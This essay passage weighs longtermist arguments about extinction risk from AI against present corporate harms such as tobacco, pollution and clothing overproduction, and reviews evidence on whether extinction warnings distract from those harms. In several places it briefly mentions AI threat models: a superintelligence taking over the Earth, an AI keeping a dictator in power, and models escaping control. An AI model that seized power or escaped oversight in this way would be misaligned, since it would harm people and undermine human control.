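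On the same estimate of the future, further spending on asteroid detection or pandemic prevention saves fewer lives per dollar than the nets do. So at Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population figure, the case depends on AI, and they acknowledge that there is no hard evidence for the AI numbers. They also say it is crucial to their argument that the problem is neglected. When they wrote, the only major foundation focusing on AI safety spent less than $30 million a year on it, a small fraction of what funders spend now. But the work would have to be 4,000 times less effective than they assumed for the nets to save more lives per dollar.

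### Thorstad's reply

These totals assume that humanity will last a very long time if it survives the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) asks what happens if the danger continues.

Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20 per cent, humanity has only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries. Getting through this century is worth v ÷ r, or five centuries: this one and an average of four more. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, say a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. The chance of getting through rises by f × r, which is two percentage points, so the gain is

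f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v,

or a tenth of one century.

Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth gains a tenth of a century whether the risk is put at 20 per cent or 2 per cent, because the smaller reduction at 2 per cent protects a longer future. Cutting it by one percentage point instead gains a twentieth of a century at 20 per cent and half a century at 2 per cent. In this model, a high risk makes preventing extinction less valuable, since something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Campaigners often quote high risks to show the opposite, that preventing extinction is important.

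At 10 billion lives a century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives, about six times as many as the same cut would save among people alive now. But with 100 trillion future people, the figure would have been 2 trillion.

Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain larger. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain is half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5 centuries. If humanity spreads through space in every direction and value grows with the cube of time, the gain is about 60 centuries. An institution that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, not just this one, would add only five-ninths of a century.

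Reducing the risk of extinction this century is worth most if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk drops to 0.1 per cent a century from next century. If humanity survives this century, it could then expect about 1,000 more, so raising its chance of survival by two percentage points would add about 20 centuries to its expected future.

Gain, in centuries, from cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth:

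| How long the danger lasts | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 100 trillion future people is spread over 10,000 centuries, and humanity can expect to last that long only if the risk of extinction averages about 0.01 per cent a century. Anyone who uses their estimate and also puts today's risk at 20 per cent a century is assuming that the risk will fall 2,000-fold.

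### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this period to end and finds each too weak.

Humanity may grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But a country with a twentieth of the world's people already has a twentieth of the world's incentive to prevent extinction, so uniting with all the others would multiply its incentive by 20 at most. This is well short of the increase required for the argument to work.

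Growing wealth is another proposed reason the risk might fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economics researcher, argued that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad replies that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the danger, and that countries tend to rely on one another to pay for global safety.

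The third is settling other planets, which would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Toby Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks combined. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, the most important one here, which is that AI itself might end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nuclear weapons are a threat for as long as they exist, but humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. If that goes well, the new system might protect people from all other threats. The post gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI or another development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5 per cent and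 not 0.5 or 50, the author called it "just my subjective judgement".

Even a small chance that the danger will end makes a large difference. If there is a 5 per cent chance that risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, and otherwise the danger never ends, the average gain is about 1.1 centuries, 11 times as much as before. If risk would fall to 0.01 per cent instead, the average gain is about 10 centuries.

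The post makes a similar point about the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year. At that rate, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. Another economist thought the rate was at least ten times too high, and a rate one-tenth as high gives an average of 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two rates equally believable should expect 5,500 years, which is much closer to 10,000 than one might guess.

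The weakness of the AI argument is that superintelligence may arrive more than once. Companies and governments could keep building new designs for centuries, and each might be dangerous in its own way. A system able to prevent this forever would need enormous power, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves warn that an AI could keep a dictator's regime in place permanently. Still, it's hard to rule out that such a system would work. Thorstad is right that the vast numbers depend on an assumption longtermists often leave unstated, but they can keep much of their case even if they give it only a modest probability.

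He also acknowledges that his argument doesn't affect the case based on people alive now. Measures such as Shulman and Thornley's are worth their cost to living Americans, however many centuries follow.

### People who may never exist

Many people think that failing to create someone wrongs nobody, since that person never exists. Philosophers call views like this person-affecting. If such a view is right, extinction is a disaster for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss.

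Bostrom accepted in 2003 that his conclusion would change if only people already alive counted. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, a loss he thought comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He added that people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps through advances in medicine, and that even a 1 per cent chance of this could be worth a great deal to them. But that would also give them a reason to want technology to advance faster, so that they benefit before they die of old age.

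Bostrom argues against the person-affecting view by quoting a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit supposed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second ends human history. Anyone who agrees with him is counting something besides the people who die.

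Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not leave the world empty, since an AI or a dictator might rule a vast population for a very long time. Those people would exist anyway, and it would be good to make their lives better. This is a sound reason to work on AI safety, but it concerns bad futures other than extinction, so it can't show that preventing extinction should come before preventing harm by firms.

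The other reply is about climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who aren't yet born, and climate policy affects who is born, because it changes how people live and when they have children. If nobody owed anything to people whose existence depends on the choice, there would be little reason to protect future generations from a hotter planet. Greaves and MacAskill think that conclusion is clearly wrong.

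An intermediate view is that people should make future lives better but need not make sure there are more of them. On this view, the harm that today's emissions do to people in 2300 counts, but the absence of people who would never be born because of extinction does not. This gives someone a reason to give fossil fuels higher priority, but no new reason to do the same for extinction.

The longtermist argument also requires a benefit to count equally whenever it arrives. If people discount future lives by 1 per cent a year merely because they come later, an endless future is worth about as much as 100 years counted at full value. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of specialists supported a rate of zero.

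### Tiny probabilities

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Greaves and MacAskill use this example to introduce an objection that philosophers call fanaticism, which they consider one of the most likely ways their argument could fail.

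Refusing such gambles also causes problems. Imagine a series of bets that starts with a modest, guaranteed benefit. Each later bet offers a much larger prize than the one before but is very slightly less likely to pay out, and the last will almost certainly pay nothing. Someone who prefers the first bet to the last must at some point turn down a much larger prize because it is very slightly less likely, and it's difficult to find a sensible point at which to do that.

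Greaves and MacAskill also argue that governments don't face probabilities this small. In their example, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear bicycle helmets to avoid risks of one in a million. At the same rate, a private donor's gift of $10,000 has a one in 10 billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that few ordinary decisions depend on odds that small.

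The argument involves two small probabilities, the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe and the chance that the future is as large as the argument requires. The helmet example addresses only the first. The main estimate of 10²⁴ lives comes almost entirely from unlikely futures in which people or machines fill other star systems. The 100 trillion estimate is much less open to this objection because it requires only that humanity survive on Earth for as long as a typical species.

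### Effects nobody can foresee

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of promoting science. People today may be missing something just as important.

They answer that the long-term effects of extinction are unusually predictable. Most effects of an action fade or get lost among other causes, but extinction is permanent. We don't need to know what people will value in the year 5000 to know that they can't value anything if they don't exist. Safety research could backfire, but Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to consider that as likely as success.

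However, efforts to reduce extinction risk could backfire. According to Thorstad, leading researchers on existential risk oppose developing ways to deflect asteroids, because somebody could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth. A project meant to reduce the risk therefore may not do so. This uncertainty matters more for AI safety than for tobacco taxes, whose main effects governments have already observed.

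Tobacco taxes have unforeseeable effects too. Bostrom argues that saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower total existential risk by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. If he's right, a longtermist can't rank a tobacco tax by its health benefits alone. But nobody can tell whether the tax would raise or lower the risk, so its effect on that risk is no reason to favour or oppose it.

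### Other harms that reach far ahead

Counting future people is a reason to work on other risks as well as AI. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discusses climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as four of the biggest risks. He thinks AI is by far the most dangerous, and he puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for climate change.

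A harm can also last for centuries without threatening humanity's survival. Some of the carbon dioxide from a coal plant will stay in the air for thousands of years. Suppose, for illustration, that this century's emissions leave a climate that kills 3 million people a year for the next 1,000 years, or 3 billion in total. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, a 1 in 33,000 risk of extinction is equally bad. If humanity instead faces a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, extinction prevents only about 50 billion lives, and the hotter climate causes deaths for only about 500 years, or 1.5 billion in total. The two harms are then equal at an extinction risk of 3 per cent. This comparison counts a life cut short as equal to a life that never begins, which favours the climate side. With a short future, the ranking is about as uncertain as it was when counting only people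 alive now.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for acting on coal much more than the case for acting on cigarettes. A government in 2126 can still ban smoking and prevent most of the smoking deaths that would otherwise follow, but it can't easily remove carbon released a century earlier. The burnt coats are like cigarettes in this respect, except for the emissions from making them. Some manufactured chemicals are more like carbon because they hardly break down, though their harm is much less certain. Someone who wants to put corporate harm first for the sake of future generations should therefore concentrate on lasting pollution, even though tobacco may well kill more people today.

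It is harder to say how long the effects of corporate power last. Individual companies rarely last long, but the laws and roads they lobby for can outlive them. To hold power for many centuries, companies would have to become much more durable than they have ever been, and AI is one way that could happen. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian state that uses superintelligence to detect every rebellion and then hands control to it. A company that developed superintelligence first might do the same, and its power would then be an existential risk from AI.

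### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Long-lasting harm might also threaten humanity indirectly, by weakening its ability to recover from shocks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She calls a risk accumulative if many smaller disruptions wear down the systems people depend on, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

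Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has taken nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made it almost impossible for people to agree on facts, governments watch everyone, and household devices are full of security holes. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot because they no longer believe officials, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems could have ended civilisation on its own.

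She uses the distinction to question the usual separation between AI's present harms and its existential risks. Hinton, for example, told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. If harms can accumulate this way, disinformation and mass unemployment may be early stages of the catastrophe that Hinton fears.

The least convincing part of Kasirzadeh's story is that the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before, and people rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but economies recovered from it. Bostrom counts a collapse without recovery as an existential catastrophe, but says that anyone who predicts one has to explain why people wouldn't eventually rebuild. Kasirzadeh describes the collapse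 in detail but says much less about why people wouldn't recover from it.

Kasirzadeh writes only about harm from AI, but she compares its build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible. Excess fossil fuel production therefore fits this pattern better than any other kind of overproduction. A hotter climate could leave countries with less food and money to cope with a war or a pandemic. To be existential, the damage would still have to make recovery impossible. Thorstad puts the warming that might cause extinction at 10 to 20°C, which might require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth.

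Tobacco doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's scenario, although it kills millions of people every year. Its victims are mostly older, their deaths are spread out, and the institutions needed after a disaster keep working. Unsold clothes fit even less well. Companies that release AI products faster than they would if they paid for the harm are overproducing in the economists' sense, and this could add to each of the pressures in the scenario.

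## Whether concern for one harm reduces concern for the other

A government can tax tobacco and pay for AI safety research at the same time, and by ordinary cost-benefit standards it should do both. Some critics of extinction warnings doubt that it will, because they think that the more people hear about extinction, the less they do about harm that is already happening. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument: worry about extinction takes talent, funding and attention away from people who are suffering now.

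The claim that concern for one harm reduces concern for the other is causal, so it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a newspaper prints four stories a week about present harm from AI, such as biased software, and then adds three a week about extinction. If the editor allows only four stories about AI, just one about present harm is left. If the new stories replace football reports, there are still four. If they make readers curious about AI, the editor may ask for six about present harm. The newspaper prints three stories about extinction in every case, so counting those stories can't show whether they reduce coverage of present harm.

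Concern about extinction from AI could distract from present harms in several ways. Readers might worry less about bias or pollution after hearing of something worse. Editors, foundations and researchers might switch topics, and legislators have time for only a limited number of hearings. AI companies might also encourage talk of distant danger because it keeps attention off what they are doing now. Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same issue.

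### The *Nature* editorial and Price's reply

The best-known version of the argument is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors thought that talk of an all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They wanted consultations on AI to include researchers who study its harms and people from the communities most at risk. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes that passage and complains that the editors dismissed the risk of extinction without engaging with the arguments for it.

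The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price made a similar complaint in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. Anyone who tells others to drop the subject therefore has to be extremely sure of being right, and he thinks *Nature* can't have had the expertise for that.

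Price is right that the editors use the wrong standard for taking a risk seriously. But his principle covers only when to take a risk seriously, not how much attention to give it. Even if extinction is a real danger, talk about it could draw money away from work on biased software. Price grants that time and money are limited, and answers that people should study both kinds of AI risk together because separate specialists would waste effort. The distraction argument, however, is about what people actually do, not what they should do. His reply also doesn't refute the editors' point about an international race. If warnings about extinction speed up that race, people who fear extinction have more reason than most to worry.

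### Three experiments with headlines

Researchers have tested the effect on readers more carefully than any other effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June.

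Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with the article's opening lines. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

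Change in average rating among people who read the existential-threat headlines, compared with the control group:

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
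| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not generally make people less worried about immediate harm, and in Study 1 they made people more worried about it. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm whichever headlines they had read.

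One result fits the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, about three or four of which would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if all were false. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger Study 3, the rating rose by 0.11, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The p-value they report implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of much more than 0.2 is unlikely among Americans. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and may have reacted differently.

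These experiments measure how a few headlines change people's opinions during one survey, and years of coverage might change them more. The ratings also let people give every problem a high score, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. And because the control group read nothing, the experiments show the effect of adding extinction stories to what people read. If a newspaper prints them in place of stories about bias, its readers also miss whatever those stories would have taught them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

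### Making people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 Americans saw messages about AI, four at a time, and had to choose the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, mental health and inequality. Even its best result, among people aged 18 to 24, was fourth out of six.

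Extinction warnings are the least persuasive message, so they seem unlikely to distract the public from the others. But Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public cares little about an issue, so the warnings could influence a minister without persuading voters.

They also had a practical purpose, since several of them work for organisations concerned about AI's dangers. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, hoping this will create demand for rules against AI risks in general, including extinction. If campaigners take that advice, present harms will get more publicity because of fear of extinction. A worker who lost a job to software might still feel used if the resulting law dealt mainly with superintelligence.

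### Grants and policy after the 2023 warnings

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, examined whether the wave of extinction warnings that spring drew attention away from present harms. Using Google data from January 2022 onwards, he estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for present harms and for the people and groups that work on them. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Grunewald admits that his model leaves out other causes that probably matter. He works on AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction.

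He also looked at grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over how long. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not a slower effect, because foundations can take many months to change course. The grants also don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. AI safety has attracted far more money since then.

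The evidence from governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. At the British summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle those other harms. Even if that is true, the summit is the clearest case in Grunewald's evidence of extinction getting most of the attention.

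### What AI researchers work on

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to assign one main subject to each of 69,290 research papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety, defined as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. The share on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, so the growth in safety's share came from other subjects. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number on ethics must have at least doubled.

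Silva and Oduro nevertheless argue that safety now overshadows present harm, and the case rests on influence as well as numbers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. The leading AI companies' published safety frameworks have a similar gap. They set out what a company will do if a model could help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape control, but most, except Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no such threshold for racial discrimination. If governments copy these frameworks, the law could neglect discrimination even though many researchers study it.

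Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from the two fields and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same group. This suggests that safety did not grow mainly by recruiting people who already worked on ethics. It may still have attracted students who would otherwise have chosen ethics, but the study doesn't measure this.

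Some present harms get almost no research, and fear of extinction is probably not the reason. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched about 18,000 papers from leading conferences in 2025 and found ten on how AI affects people's thinking and mental health, for example through addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. The most common safety topics were false information and discrimination, which are present harms too.

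Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes, though they say the list relies heavily on their own impressions. The law requires companies to deal with certain harms. Companies also prefer to fix problems that put customers off, and some harms are easier to detect than others. Researchers choose problems that promise quick results, and universities tend to follow the industry. On this account, much of the distraction comes from commercial pressure. A company has much more reason to fix a chatbot that gives wrong answers than to encourage people to use it less.

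### The argument from limited resources

Brookings advises putting AI's urgent risks first, partly because policymakers and researchers have limited and shrinking resources. It therefore welcomed the 2025 Paris AI summit's move away from existential risk.

A small team with a fixed budget has to trade work on one harm against work on the other. If a ministry has 20 people working on AI, each one it moves to extinction risk is one fewer working on biased software. But if the ministry hires another 20 because it is alarmed about extinction, nobody has to move. Some work also serves both purposes. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay by Brauner and Chan for *Time*, mentions audits and human oversight of AI systems, for example.

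Scarcity alone doesn't show which problem should come first, since someone who thinks extinction is likely could use the same argument to postpone work on bias. Brookings's conclusion also depends on its outdated judgement that dangerous AI is remote. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues were less inclined to choose, and named disinformation among their top three concerns about as often as AI with dangerous capabilities.

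Brookings also assumes that attention taken away from extinction risk will go to other harms, but it could just as easily go to growth. Trippenbach and colleagues expected American policy to favour faster AI development unless the public demanded otherwise.

### Cigarettes and smoke

All of this evidence concerns harm from AI, and none of it measures whether talk of extinction takes attention away from cigarettes, exhaust fumes or burnt coats. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other social issues were, but their article reports only the ratings of AI's effects.

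Concern about extinction from AI probably draws less attention, if any, away from overproduction than from biased software. Reporters who cover smoking seldom cover AI, and health officials don't share a budget with AI researchers. The two harms are more likely to compete for front-page coverage, time in parliament, and money from donors who will support any cause.

Grunewald offers a closer parallel. Burning fuel causes both air pollution, which kills people now, and climate change, whose worst effects lie ahead. If fear of a distant catastrophe distracts people from present harm, we would expect climate campaigns to have slowed efforts to clean the air. Grunewald cites the air-quality specialist Santosh Harish, who doubts that they did. In his view, rich countries brought air pollution under control before they took up climate change, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution.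 The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over the past three decades, but it might have fallen faster if nobody had been talking about climate change.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one group headlines about extinction from AI and another group headlines about sport, then ask everyone to divide $100 of public money between AI safety, tobacco control, clean air and several other causes. They should ask again a month later, because an effect that fades by then would hardly matter. If the amounts given to clean air have a standard deviation of $10, about 1,600 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of $1. The total of about 3,200 people is smaller than the number who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

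Such an experiment would not show what legislators and foundations do. To study that, researchers could count hearings and grants on tobacco and pollution before and after a burst of AI news, such as the one in May 2023, and compare countries where the news got a lot of coverage with countries where it got little.

### Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

In 2023 the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that AI laboratories' reports direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They called the promises AI companies had made to the White House that summer "toothless". In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the everyday errors of current chatbots. She also says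 the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

Anthropic's warnings evidently haven't scared investors away. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, a record for any company, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Investors may simply have expected its products to sell, so this doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money.

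The claim that extinction talk weakens regulation looks doubtful after the American elections of 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, which wanted to stop states from regulating AI (Stan, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026). Public First, which favours tighter rules, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

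The AI industry's own warnings of catastrophe made its money awkward for candidates to accept, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). If talk of extinction protected companies from regulation, Leading the Future should have benefited from it instead. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. AI safety groups and donors spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Fear of extinction can't fully explain these results, because Sledge found that voters were also angry about data centres and jobs.

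A company that supports regulation could still gain from extinction warnings if the rules suited it better than its rivals. Gebru describes this kind of regulatory capture. Other companies have reasons to play down the risk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) lists Nick Clegg alongside Gebru among those who say that extinction talk distracts from pressing problems. Clegg then ran global affairs at Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Meta also gives money to Brookings, which discloses this and says that donations don't influence its findings. Because companies have interests on both sides, those interests are a poor guide to how dangerous AI is.

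On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacks the company. The same organisation had released the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The new statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the details behind these charges, including that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

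More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include Max Tegmark, who fears extinction, and Émile Torres, who wrote a paper with Gebru tracing the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics. Bill McKibben, who had signed the earlier statement, also signed this one, as did Huw Price and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

The signatories accept part of the critics' charge, since they agree that a company has used talk of safety to sell itself. But many of them fear extinction, and that fear led them to oppose an AI company just before its share sale. Some of the others, such as the co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI, have business interests of their own. Such a group can also condemn one company more easily than it can agree on a law. Tegmark, for example, wants a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, which Verdon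 would presumably oppose.

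## What each priority asks of regulators

People who want fewer deaths from smoke and people who fear extinction from AI both ask governments to restrain companies, but the two dangers require different kinds of rules. A government can wait for evidence that a product kills people, then tax the product and raise the tax later if too little changes. It can't learn about extinction by trial and error, so a rule to prevent it has to address a danger nobody has yet seen.

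| | Harm from products today | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a rule | Evidence of harm, such as deaths from smoke | A plausible route to harm, such as a model that could escape control |
| When the rule acts | Usually while the product is on sale | Before a company releases a model, or even trains it |
| What it targets | How much firms make, what goes into it, and how they dispose of it | What a model can do and how well its developer controls it |
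| Who must prove what | Usually the government or a victim must show that the product does harm | Under the strictest proposals, the developer must show that the model is safe |
| Cost of a rule that is too weak | More deaths until the government corrects it | Possibly everyone's death |
| Cost of a rule that is too strict | Dearer goods and lost jobs | Lost or delayed benefits, and power for whoever grants permission |

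Many rules don't fit neatly under either priority. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, even though the potential harm is ordinary. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the effects of a weak climate rule are also hard to reverse. Neither European nor American law requires an AI developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

### Taxing the harm

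The standard remedy for an external cost is a tax equal to it. In the earlier example, each unit costs $20 to make and does $30 of harm to outsiders, and competing firms make 80 units when 50 would be best. A $30 tax raises their cost to $50 a unit, so the price rises to $50 and buyers purchase 50 units. The government collects $1,500, which equals the harm done by the remaining 50 units, so it could fully compensate the people harmed.

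To set the tax, officials need to know only the harm per unit, not the best output, and even a poor estimate helps. If they estimate the harm at $10, firms make 70 units, which is 20 too many. On average, each of those 20 units is worth $10 less than its full cost, so the loss is $200, compared with $450 without a tax. If officials estimate the harm at $50, firms make 20 units too few, and the loss is again $200. Officials can change the rate when better evidence arrives, but this can't reverse any deaths that occurred in the meantime.

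A tax on the harm gives firms a reason to make their products cleaner, which a tax on the product does not. Suppose, as before, that someone invents a $5 filter that removes all the harm. A firm that pays $30 for the harm from each unit will fit the filter and save $25. If the firm instead pays $30 for every unit it sells, clean or dirty, it has no reason to fit the filter.

Tobacco is an awkward case because a tax that covered only the harm from secondhand smoke would be much lower than most health campaigners want. To justify a higher tax, they have to count the harm to addicted or misled smokers too.

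### The EU ban on destroying unsold clothes

The European Union has banned large companies from destroying unsold clothes, accessories and shoes since 19 July 2026. Medium-sized companies should follow in 2030, according to the European Commission's *New EU rules to stop the destruction of unsold clothes and shoes* (2026). Blumine's *The EU Ban on the Destruction of Unsold Clothing* (2026), an opinion piece on an EU website for industry, defines medium-sized companies as those with 50 to 249 employees and a turnover of up to €50 million. Smaller firms are exempt.

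Large companies may still destroy goods that are dangerous, that break the law or infringe intellectual property, or that have defects that can't feasibly be repaired. They may also destroy clothes that can't be prepared for reuse because a logo or recognisable design won't come off, and clothes that they can't sell, donate or otherwise pass on. That last exemption could be large. Blumine warns that the businesses that would reuse the clothes are still weak, and that out-of-fashion garments are hard to sell.

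The ban applies only once a firm has made too much. The coat shop in the earlier example gets $2 for each leftover coat and orders about 1,300. If the ban meant it had to pay $1 to have each leftover sorted and given away, it would order about 1,230 coats and expect about 270 leftovers, down from 325. The ban therefore discourages overproduction slightly, but somebody else still has to find a use for most of the surplus coats. Firms also destroy only about a fifth of their unsold textiles, so the ban doesn't affect what happens to the rest.

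A charge on every unsold coat, whatever happens to it, would reduce output more, as the $10 disposal cost did in the earlier example.

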